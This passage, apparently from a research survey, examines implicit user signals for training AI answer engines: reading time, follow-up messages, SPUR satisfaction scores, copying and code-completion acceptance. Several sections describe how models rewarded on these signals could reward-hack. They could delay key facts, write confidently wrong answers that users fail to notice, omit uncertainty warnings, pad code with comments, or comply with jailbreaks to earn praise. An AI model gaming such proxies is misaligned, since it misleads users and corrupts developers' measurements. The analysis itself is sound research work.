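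The team then trained reward models on these comparisons. A reward model predicts feedback, and its predictions can serve as the reward signal in training. Models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with both mouse and gaze data reached 64%, which fell to 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

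The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

Next they used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other. An AI judge, a language model that grades answers, scored their answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10. Training on the text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12, while training on the predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, possibly because the webcam estimates were noisy.

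Even the larger gain is modest, and human raters checked only one of the eight models, trained with both mouse and gaze, on 30 questions. They gave its answers higher overall scores than those it wrote before DPO, and found them more relevant.

These signals would also be harder to use in an answer engine than the experiment suggests. When one person reads two answers to the same question side by side, their reading speed affects both times, so the difference gives some information about the answers. Most answer engines show only one answer. In the single-answer part of the study, mouse and gaze data explained only about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

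### What else changes time on screen

Reading speed and confusion can distort time on screen as a measure of usefulness. Someone may spend a minute on an answer because it is useful, because the language is unfamiliar or because two sentences contradict each other. Chang and colleagues found that some people read steadily to the end, others repeatedly went back, and some barely read the answer. While preparing a laboratory study of AI Overviews, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, also noticed that people took longer over their tasks when a researcher stayed in the room.

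Screen size and answer length affect how much users scroll, even when they are equally satisfied. In Allawati and colleagues' study, the computer screen showed an average of 44% of the results page before the user scrolled. On a phone, a long answer may take several swipes to read. An engine that treats an immediate downward scroll as a bad sign could penalize that answer on a phone but accept it on a large monitor.

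The length of an answer also affects how well cursor position indicates where someone is looking. Chang and colleagues found that the mouse followed the eyes closely on medium and long answers, because participants had to move it over the text to scroll. With short answers they could leave it anywhere, so its position was a poor guide to where they were looking. Most phones have no cursor to track.

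Design changes can shift all these measurements at once. In the randomised experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent longer on a search task when the answer had reference links, and less time when highlighting showed how uncertain the answer was. The links had the largest effect in the first three tasks, and the effect later faded, so some of the extra time may have come from novelty. Someone running a short A/B test would have seen the early increase and could have mistaken it for lasting interest.

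Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (2026) reports that, in ordinary browsing, 46% of people searching for a particular brand or website were still active on the results page after 21 seconds if it had an AI Overview, compared with 12% if it didn't. Google chooses which searches get an overview, and the data come from users of a marketing tool, so the overview may not explain the whole gap. But people who already know which site they want have little reason to want more time on the results page, and a rule that equated time with satisfaction would score the delay as an improvement.

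Such shifts can make a metric like Session Success Rate misleading by changing its error rates. Suppose a new layout keeps everyone on the page a little longer, and the model now correctly labels 73% of good abandonments as good instead of 68%, but also labels 37% of bad ones as good instead of 32%. If half of all abandonments are good, the measured share of good abandonments rises from 50% to 55% even though the true share is still 50%. In the earlier example, a real improvement of ten points raised the measured share by only 3.6 points.

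Microsoft checks whether both versions in an experiment supply the necessary data equally well. If the new version interferes with the recording of scrolling or visibility, Hwang and colleagues use other measures. This check catches missing data more easily than complete data whose meaning has changed, so they also call for regular new reviews by human judges.

### How a model could game time on screen

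Suppose someone asks when a museum opens. One answer gives the time in its first line, and the reader leaves after four seconds. Another begins with the history of the building and gives the opening time at the end, so the reader stays for 25 seconds and scrolls to the end. A model rewarded for time on screen would learn to write the second answer. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

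In tests, some companies already treat more time on screen as better. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes an image-based shopping assistant, counts a longer average stay and a larger share of users scrolling to the end as improvements. Shoppers may enjoy browsing, and the developers also track whether people interact with the answer and return later. For the museum question, though, both time and scrolling would favour the worse answer.

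Adjusting for size keeps a model from gaining just by filling more of the screen. If a short answer fills a fifth of the screen for ten seconds, its attributed reading time is 2 seconds, while an answer that fills the whole screen for as long gets 10. Dividing by the visible area makes the two equal. A model could still gain by using harder words or putting the important fact last, because both slow the reader down without taking up more space.

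Williams and colleagues largely left out features that the search engine controls directly, such as whether the page shows a weather box, because a system that optimises for predicted satisfaction could learn to show weather boxes everywhere if they correlate with satisfaction. Swipes and reading time seemed safer because they come from the user. But a language model controls the length of an answer, the position of the key fact and the difficulty of the sentences, so it can influence swipes and reading time much more than a search engine can.

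Combining several signals reduces the reward for crude padding. Under Microsoft's rules for abandoned searches, an answer is less likely to count as a success if it leads people to scroll through the page or search again. But a clear, confident answer with the wrong opening time for a museum would pass every test, because the reader wouldn't discover the error until they got there. They would study the answer, see no reason to scroll or search again, and leave.

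Rewarding time on screen could also discourage models from being honest about uncertainty. The highlighting in *Human Trust in AI Search* shortened visits, especially on tasks where it marked a lot of uncertainty. If a model's own warnings had the same effect, training for longer visits would teach it to leave them out.

Microsoft uses Session Success Rate to compare versions of its search engine, which optimises the metric less strongly than training a model to maximise it would. Wang and colleagues propose using predicted satisfaction directly as a reward. With a correlation of 0.46, the predictor would give high scores to many answers that users don't like, and training would tend to make the model produce them.

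In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the models' answers became about 11% shorter, not padded, after training on mouse-based preferences. But the experiment used a single round of training on a fixed set of answers, and no one read the retrained models' answers with the mouse recorder running, so the models had no chance to learn which ways of writing keep a reader on the page.

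## What follow-up messages reveal about the answer before them

Users who reply to a bad answer may say what was wrong with it, whereas clicking away gives no reason. Suppose a user has asked an answer engine to plan a trip to Padua. "Those are last year's dates" suggests that the engine retrieved the wrong page. "The hotel's page says 140 euros, not 104" suggests that it found the right page but copied the price wrongly. "You forgot the hotels" suggests that it never searched for them. A click log could look the same in all three cases, so follow-up messages can help with credit assignment where clicks can't.

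Many follow-up messages contain no feedback. Before an engine can learn from these messages, it has to separate complaints and praise from curiosity, new topics and changes of mind.

### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' messages into four negative kinds and one positive kind. One author read the first 300 conversations of two or more turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

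| Kind of feedback | Example after the Padua answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant, how do I get to Padua by train?" | 37 |
| Correction | "No, I asked about 2025, not 2024." | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Which station does that train leave from?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you, that's perfect." | 9 |

Corrections are the most useful kind of follow-up because they show the developer what to change, but they made up fewer than one in five cases. A request for clarification is milder than the other negative kinds and implies that the answer was on the right track but left out something the user expected. Praise is rare, probably because, unlike a correction, it doesn't help the user get a better answer.

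Users who rephrase a request ignore the answer and start again. Search researchers have long treated rephrasing as a bad sign, and Aliannejadi and colleagues write that it often means the system hasn't yet met the user's need. But the mobile study in the previous section showed that the link between rephrasing and an unmet need can be weak. In a chat, users sometimes make that link explicit by writing "I meant" or "actually, I wanted", phrases that rarely appear in rewritten search queries.

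How often users give feedback depends heavily on what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same five kinds but labelled every user message after the first. Some of their conversations came from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. In 30 of 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, they counted the user's second message as feedback. WildChat users bring longer and more complex tasks, which may explain part of the high rate, but the definition is also broad. One of their examples is a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot, which could be a complaint about the first plot or the next step in making it.

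### Curiosity, new topics and changed wishes

A user who likes the Padua plan may ask which restaurants are near the venue. If this new request shows anything about the answer, it is probably that the answer was useful. Similarly, in the previous section's poster example, the user's next search followed the overview's advice. Another user may move on to a question about tax returns, which reveals almost nothing about the plan.

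Liu and colleagues don't count a message as feedback if it merely continues the conversation or follows up on an answer. Aliannejadi and colleagues think topic changes and follow-up questions could serve as implicit feedback, but note that there is little research on how to interpret them.

One test is whether a good first answer would have made the message unnecessary. A travel plan that recommends a train should name the station, so a question about the station points to a gap. A question about restaurants doesn't, because the plan didn't need to list them. The test leaves some cases unclear. In one LMSYS conversation, a user asked how the model worked, received a general description, and then asked whether they could build it on their own computer. An automatic detector labelled the second question a request for clarification. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had considered it a new request,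 but they could see why the first answer might have seemed incomplete.

A change in what the user wants is harder to spot because it looks like a correction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The first recipe was a reasonable answer to the first request. If a developer trained a model on the message as a correction, the model might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

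### Reading messages at scale

A large service receives far more messages than people can read, so developers use language models to sort them. In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open-weight model, the five definitions and asked it to copy out each piece of feedback and name its kind. It returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (43% precision), and missed 43 of the 101 cases that the human reader found. It named the right kind in only 38 cases, but it never confused praise with criticism.

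When the researchers left out the definitions and asked only for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693, and none matched the human labels. It often copied the user's original request, which came before the answer and so couldn't be feedback on it. Asking Mixtral to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave the top score to more than 96% of its findings.

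With the definitions, the same method extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from about 334,000 conversations, with roughly 15 negative cases for every positive one. At 43% precision, only about 75,000 of the 173,859 would be genuine.

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with examples for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. On their fully labelled conversations, the model found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked were feedback. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better, but people also disagree about these labels. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two readers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. On whether a message contained feedback at all, kappa was 0.65 in the 2024 study and 0.70 in Liu and colleagues' study.

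*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR, a method developed at Microsoft. SPUR learns the signs of satisfaction from conversations that users have rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, instead of starting with fixed kinds of feedback. It does this in three steps.

1. GPT-4 reads each rated conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user's messages express satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
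2. It condenses these reasons, 100 at a time, into a list of ten signs of satisfaction and another of ten signs of dissatisfaction. Each new batch includes the previous list, so the final version draws on all the conversations.
3. It checks a new conversation for all 20 signs. An absent sign gets 0 points, and a sign that is present gets 1 to 10, depending on how much it is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction.

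The final score is

satisfaction score = points for signs of satisfaction − points for signs of dissatisfaction

and can range from −100 to 100. If a user thanks the assistant (8 points), asks an interested question (5) and points out an error (6), the score is 8 + 5 − 6 = 7.

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, using 0.8% of them to learn the signs. They scored its predictions against users' thumbs ratings by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall. SPUR scored 75.4, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without the learned lists. But a simple regression on a numerical summary of each conversation's text, which is much cheaper to run, scored 73.3, only about two points below SPUR. Microsoft's account of the work reports a smaller gap between SPUR and GPT-4 alone than the paper does, with scores of 77.4 and 74.1.

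An open reward model trained on other people's preferences scored only 52.7, so outside raters' preferences are evidently a poor guide to whether the person in the conversation was satisfied.

SPUR's lists have to fit the product. On three sets of conversations from more specialised assistants, including one for bookings, lists learned from the same data improved F1 scores by 9% to 21% over lists learned from Copilot. SPUR also has no neutral category, although many messages contain no feedback, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) had to treat scores close to zero as neutral when comparing it with other methods. Even so, *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) adopted SPUR's score as a measure of user experience, and *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a SPUR-style list as a baseline.

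Some of SPUR's signs conflict with the five kinds of feedback. It counts a polite correction as a sign of satisfaction, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues count every correction as negative. Both can be right, because SPUR scores the whole conversation and the five kinds concern a single answer. Someone who patiently corrects a hotel price may like the assistant even though it gave the wrong price. A developer who trained on the conversation score could reward that wrong answer. SPUR also counts an abrupt change of topic as a bad sign, although the user may have finished with the previous topic.

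Running GPT-4 on every conversation would have been too expensive because Copilot had already handled more than 5 billion. Lin and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to recognise two of the signs, gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them on live conversations for a week. Users gave more of their positive feedback with the thumbs buttons and more of their negative feedback in messages, so the buttons alone would overstate how satisfied users were.

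### The ChatGPT classifier

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied automatic classifiers to a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. One classifier used the user's follow-up message to label the interaction before it as good, bad or unknown (Solveo, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT*). By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was seven to one for self-expression and lowest for multimedia and technical help.

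In the LMSYS data, by contrast, negative feedback was about 15 times as common as praise. Many LMSYS users had come to test models, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted only explicit praise as positive feedback, so the difference doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users were much happier. Ratios of positive to negative feedback are therefore comparable only if the same classifier produced them on similar traffic.

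The ChatGPT researchers could compare their classifier with ratings that users gave directly. According to a passage quoted in National Review, both measures were higher for "Asking" messages, in which people seek information or advice. This is some evidence that the classifier can rank broad types of use correctly.

Checking the classifier against human readers gave much less reassuring results. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people who labelled 149 WildChat conversations agreed on interaction quality with a kappa of only 0.13, barely better than chance. If people can't agree on what a follow-up implies, their labels can't show whether the classifier is right. The classifier could still be useful for following trends across millions of conversations, as long as its errors don't change over time, but it would be very unreliable for labelling a single answer.

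### Does the feedback improve answers?

In the 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 78% of cases. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the gain came from seeing chat answers of any kind, and only a little from the praise. Adding answers that users had criticised, as examples to avoid, raised the figure from 78% to 79%.

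Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps. To rewrite criticised answers, they gave GPT-4o mini either the user's request, the original answer and the complaint, or only the request. They then trained two small models on 20,000 rewrites of each type and tested them on the benchmarks MT-Bench, which has 80 short, hand-written questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. An AI judge scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

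| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Training on the complaints raised three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered every WildBench score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained on complaints learns to guess what users have left unsaid, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

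The requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS many came from people trying to get a model to break its safety rules. These users praised the model when it complied. Training a model to earn praise could therefore teach it to comply with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the feedback is useful, but that AI judges often fail to recognise the improvements it produces. They took 1,000 real complaints and had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise the criticised answers with and without access to the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision addressed the complaint. Access to the complaint raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small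 one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged which of the two revisions was better. For the large model, it picked the uninformed revision in 55% of cases and the informed one in 33%, and the rest were ties. In cases where only the informed revision had dealt with the complaint, it picked that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

### Testing the blind spot

Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from an experiment with planted errors. They had a model insert a single error of each of four types into answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, a command to delete inactive user accounts was changed to delete every account. Because the researchers knew what the error was, they could check whether a revision had removed it.

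The large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without help and 95.6% when a simulated user explained how to fix them. A message that named the problem but not the solution added about 6 percentage points, and a bare "wrong" added about 3. The small model gained about 32 points from an explanation of the fix, 17 from a named problem and 10 from a bare "wrong". A message that names the problem is therefore considerably more useful than one that only signals displeasure, as a thumbs-down does.

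When the planted error was the only difference, the AI judge preferred the original answer to the damaged copy in more than 96% of comparisons. But when only one of the large model's two revisions had fixed the error, the judge chose that one in just 54.6% of 205 cases. Revisions made without feedback more often changed the style, and the judge may have mistaken better formatting for a better answer.

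The judge's lack of knowledge seems to matter too. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time if it had repaired the error unaided, but only 72% if it had needed the user's feedback to do so. A developer who replaces users with an AI judge may therefore lose information about the errors that the judge can't find on its own.

The count of 205 may overstate the judge's failures, because some cases may be mistakes by the model that checked the fixes. If that model wrongly marked 3% of the 2,000 uninformed revisions as unfixed, about 60 of the 205 cases could be mistakes. The check was fairly reliable on planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81 against human reviewers, but even a few mistakes can distort such a small group.

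On real complaints, the check was much less reliable, with a kappa of only 0.24 across 63 revisions. If the checker and the human reviewer each considered 60% of the revisions fixed, they would agree on 52% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 64%.

If these errors were random, they would usually make the benefit of feedback look smaller than it is by reducing the measured difference between the two revisions, but they may not be random. On real data, the check tests whether a revision did what the complaint asked, and each model had seen the complaint for only one of its two revisions. A revision that repeats the user's wording might pass more easily even if it is no better. The complaint could also be wrong. If a user mistakenly insists that the conference is in June, a revision that agrees could count as a success unless the checker detects the error. The reported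 gains of 19 and 27 points therefore show that models can follow complaints, but they are weaker evidence that the answers became more accurate.

The low kappa also weakens the finding that the AI judge chose the wrong revision in most of the large model's real cases, because some of those choices may have been correct. The planted errors are better evidence that the blind spot exists, but they don't show how large it is in ordinary conversations.

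Even a genuine complaint may not apply to other users. Before running the experiment on real data, the researchers had a model remove feedback that reflected personal taste or circumstances, and only 47.9% remained. Human reviewers agreed with 86% of the model's decisions that they checked. A developer who trained one model for everyone on all the complaints would be training it largely on individual wishes. The removed feedback could still help personalise answers for the users who wrote it.

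The 2026 experiments revise individual answers rather than train a model, so they don't overturn Liu and colleagues' poor results on WildBench. But those results depended on an AI judge, which might have had the same blind spot. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train a model on complaints, which a later section covers, and then test it on questions whose answers people or programs can check.

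### Who replies and what they notice

Users don't point out most errors. In a 2019 chatbot dataset that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used for comparison, a sample of 100 conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. People may now expect more from chatbots and correct them more often, but a lack of complaints is still poor evidence that an answer was right.

The people who reply are not a random sample. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that undergraduates often keep trying after a bad answer by clarifying what they want or helping to repair the answer. If one user makes six attempts and five others give up at once, the log can contain five complaints, all from the user who persisted. In LMSYS, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for all conversations. Developers can limit the weight of any one conversation, but they still won't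 know what the people who left thought.

Users also can't complain about errors they don't notice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain an error, users notice 80 of these errors, and a quarter of those who notice complain. The engine receives 20 complaints. If a new model makes as many errors but writes so confidently that users notice only 20, the engine receives 5. Complaints have fallen by 75% while the number of errors has stayed the same, and a model rewarded for avoiding complaints would learn to write this way.

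Some complaints are wrong, too. A user may "correct" an accurate train time because they remember an old timetable. Before training on a correction, an answer engine can compare it with the page the answer cited, but many chatbot answers have no source to check.

The engine can also influence how many people reply. An answer to the Padua question could leave out the hotels and end with "Would you like me to find somewhere to stay?" Many users would write "yes, please". SPUR counts follow-up questions and accepted suggestions as signs of satisfaction, so the incomplete answer could score higher than one that included the hotels. SPUR also credits long conversations, which further rewards spreading one answer over several messages.

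Studies show that clarifying questions can affect users separately from the quality of the results. Aliannejadi and colleagues describe research in which people had a better experience when a voice search system asked them to clarify a query, even if its performance didn't improve. In other research, a poor clarifying question made people less likely to engage with better ones later in the session. An unhelpful invitation to follow up could therefore reduce the feedback on later good answers.

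Buttons with suggested follow-up questions add another problem, because the engine chooses the words. Pressing "Which station does the train leave from?" looks like a request for clarification, and pressing "Tell me more" looks like curiosity, although the user might never have thought to type either. Users probably also press the first button more often than the others, just as they favour the first search result. The engine should record button presses separately from typed messages. It can also hide the buttons and closing questions from a small random group of users to measure how many replies people write without them.

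## Copying, editing and keeping an answer

Many users copy part of the answer into an email, a document or a program without opening a source or replying. Copying resembles clicking a search result because it takes a little effort and points to something specific.

A web page can record what text a user copied, when they copied it and how. If they selected a sentence with the mouse, the log contains that sentence. If they pressed a copy button, the log usually contains the whole answer or a whole block of code, so it shows which answer they wanted but not which part.

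Copies could restore one kind of feedback that is lost when users stop clicking, a label for one document and one query. In the Padua example, readers had no reason to open the timetable page because the answer already gave the train times. If they copy those times, the engine can use the citation beside them to credit the timetable page.

### Text selection in web search

White and Buscher (2012), in *Text Selections as Implicit Relevance Feedback*, tested a similar idea on ordinary search results. They recorded when people selected text in captions, the short descriptions under each link, and found that using these selections as feedback could significantly improve the relevance of results. Each caption belongs to one page, so a selection identifies a page just as a click does.

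In *Moving beyond text highlights*, Balakrishnan, Mehmood and Nagappan used a plug-in to record text selections on Microsoft's Bing and studied 389 queries in which someone had selected text. Precision, the share of results that are relevant, rose by 6% in the top ten. If that is a relative increase, a page with five relevant results would gain about 0.3 of a relevant result, and only for queries where people selected text.

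People also select text without copying it. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite research which found that people select text mainly to copy it or to help themselves read. Bing has since added a one-click search for text selected on its results page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search Within Search Results By Selecting Text To Search* (2023), so a selection may also mean that the user wants to know more.

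In their own experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues compared selecting with copying. Eleven postgraduate students ran 30 set queries on a collection of old computer science papers, and the system re-ranked the papers according to what the students selected or copied. For three-word queries, re-ranking by copying raised the ranking score for the top five results from 0.40 to 0.44, while re-ranking by the number of selections lowered it to 0.33. But the researchers had told the students to copy text they found relevant, so each copy was more like an explicit rating than ordinary behaviour.

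### Little public data from answer engines

Figures on how often people copy, share or export AI answers are hard to find. Wang and colleagues predicted satisfaction with AI overviews from viewing, clicking and reformulation, but not copying. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists several signals a chat assistant could learn from, including thumbs ratings and next-day visits, but doesn't mention copying either. Companies may well record copying, but outsiders have little evidence of how common it is or how well it predicts satisfaction.

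### What happens after a user accepts code

Coding tools provide much better evidence because users accept and edit the text in the same program. A completion tool shows suggested code at the cursor, and the user presses Tab to accept it. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) notes that this rate correlates strongly with how productive developers feel. The paper also measures the share of all written characters that came from completions, and how often developers actively cancel a suggestion, for example by pressing Escape. It doesn't count continuing to type as a cancellation, because an active cancellation is more likely to mean frustration.

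A user who accepts suggested code may not keep it. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) followed 62,099 suggestions from a tool that writes instructions for managing computer systems (*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*). All 3,910 users in this analysis had used the tool on more than one day.

| What the user did | Suggestions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not accept | 21,161 | 34.1% |
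| Accepted and left unedited | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted and changed less than half | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted and changed half or more | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted and replaced the main command, with few other changes | 306 | 0.5% |
| Accepted and then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |

The ordinary acceptance rate was 65.9%. Sahoo and colleagues propose a stricter "strong acceptance rate", which counts only the suggestions that users left unedited or changed slightly. That rate was 49.1%. Users went on to delete or substantially change about 10,500 suggestions, a quarter of those they accepted, and training on the Tab key alone would count these as successes. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that some users accepted a suggestion just so that they could read it properly, because the grey text was hard to review.

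The strict measure is also sometimes wrong. It counts a change to the name of the main command as a rejection, but in 346 of the 1,710 cases where users made such a change, they had only shortened a correct name to a form they preferred.

Acceptance rates are also hard to compare between products. Tools from Google, GitHub and Meta had rates of roughly 21% to 34%. Unlike these tools, Ansible Lightspeed offers code only after the user has described the task in writing. People who have just asked for code may be more likely to accept it than people who were still typing.

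Even code that users keep may be wrong. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students a code-completion tool that sometimes made deliberately unsuitable suggestions, such as making a counter go down when it should go up. Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the unsuitable ones (correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since someone who accepts almost everything will accept the unsuitable suggestions too. But acceptance had almost no relationship with how many tests the finished program passed (correlation of −0.10), so it was a poor guide to whether the suggestions had helped.

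### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

Suppose one model finishes the current word, adding 8 characters each time, and users accept 60 of its 100 suggestions. Another writes several lines at a time, adding 150 characters, and users accept 30 of 100 but later delete a third of the text. The first model has twice the acceptance rate but leaves 480 characters in the program, compared with 3,000 for the second.

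GitHub therefore also began to optimise for "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. It reports that a newer model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Favouring longer text encourages padding. GitHub found that an early version of its code-completion model, trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, wrote overly long completions with too many comments. Comments are notes for human readers, so a model can add them without changing how the program runs. GitHub called this reward hacking and introduced a penalty for unnecessary comments.

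Users don't always prefer short code. *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024) compared three assistants and found that participants building a management system accepted longer suggestions, on average, than they rejected. Comments had one of the lowest acceptance rates. Users may still accept a comment attached to useful code, which could explain why GitHub's model was not penalized for adding so many.

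A rejected suggestion can also help. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds a developer of a function's name but gets the details wrong. The developer types the correct version, and the log records a rejection. Similarly, someone may read an answer about train times, remember the right platform and copy nothing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) notes that researchers still don't understand well what separates accepted from rejected suggestions.

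### How Cursor trained its Tab model

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts the user's next change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company's developers used accepted and rejected suggestions to train the model. It can also show nothing, which is often best when it can't predict what the user will do next.

Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

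0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This kind of training needs on-policy data, which means interactions produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. Each training step changes the model, so records collected earlier come from a different version. Cursor therefore releases updated versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next step. It can do this because the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

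The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300 of them. The new one would make 790, and if the 28% is a relative increase, users would accept about 303. Users would accept almost the same number of suggestions, but unwanted ones would fall from 700 to 487. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but the result doesn't show that the model writes better code.

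An answer engine could learn from this only where it has the option of not answering. Google can leave out the AI Overview and show only ordinary results, but a chatbot normally has to answer.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software. The editor recorded a rejection if the user made another edit or didn't press Tab within ten seconds. The students in Hutchison and colleagues' experiment took 12.2 seconds on average to react to a single line, so this rule could count careful reading as rejection. RLinf's developers had too few real users, so they used an AI judge to score the completions instead. Their model's scores rose by 52%, but that doesn't show whether user acceptance is a good reward.

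### Turning edits into training data

An edit gives more precise feedback than acceptance or a complaint such as "That's wrong". If a user changes "The hotel costs 104 euros" to "The hotel costs 140 euros", the two versions show which part they objected to and what they wanted instead.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train on such a pair:

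- teach the model to write the edited version
- treat the edited version as better than the original, and train on that preference with a method such as DPO
- treat the amount of editing as a cost, and train the model to write text that needs fewer changes

Training a model to imitate a user's edited answer works best if that answer is good. Users often fix only the worst problem, in which case it is safer to train the model to prefer the edited answer over the original, because this only requires the edit to be an improvement.

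The amount of editing is a poor measure of how serious an error was. Correcting 104 to 140 changes only two characters, while replacing "Kind regards" with "Best wishes" changes more characters without correcting any error.

Because each method has different weaknesses, Misra and colleagues train several models and use the edits on new responses to choose between them. After trying each model once, the system picks the one with the lowest value of

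average editing cost − α√(log t / N)

Here t is the number of the current request, N is how many times the system has used that model, and α controls how much it experiments. The second part is larger for models the system has rarely used, so one unlucky response doesn't rule a model out. This approach performed better than methods that used only one kind of feedback, but the tests used simulated users.

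The mathematical analysis also assumes that edits tend to improve the text. For example, if an ideal model would write version B four times as often as version A, it assumes that users change A to B four times as often as they change B to A. This is plausible for a clumsy sentence in someone's own email, but much less so for a date that the user can't check. Users who trust the model may also leave its errors uncorrected.

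Like complaints, many edits reflect personal taste. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) describes a method that infers the preferences behind a user's edits and applies them to later responses without retraining the model. This method, too, was tested only with a simulated user.

Most answer engines can't collect pairs of original and edited answers, because people usually paste the text into another program before they edit it. An engine could record edits if it let users revise the answer on the page, but people who do that are probably working on drafts rather than looking up facts.

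### Who copies, and what the log misses

People copy code, drafts and lists because they need the exact text somewhere else, but they can just read a museum's opening time. Suppose users copy 40% of good code answers and 2% of good factual answers. An engine that rewarded copying across all questions would treat 98% of the good factual answers as failures. Engines should compare copying only between answers to the same question, or at least the same kind of question.

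Users may also copy an answer because they distrust it. One user might paste a surprising claim into a search engine to check it, and another might post a ridiculous answer online to mock it. In the log, these copies look the same as copies of answers that users found useful. Share links are similarly ambiguous, and a link to a whole conversation doesn't show which answer the user wanted others to see.

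Copying an answer does not show that it was right. If the engine wrongly gives a hotel's price as 104 euros and a user copies that figure into a travel budget, the engine records a success. It may also credit the hotel's page for the answer, even though the page gave the correct price.

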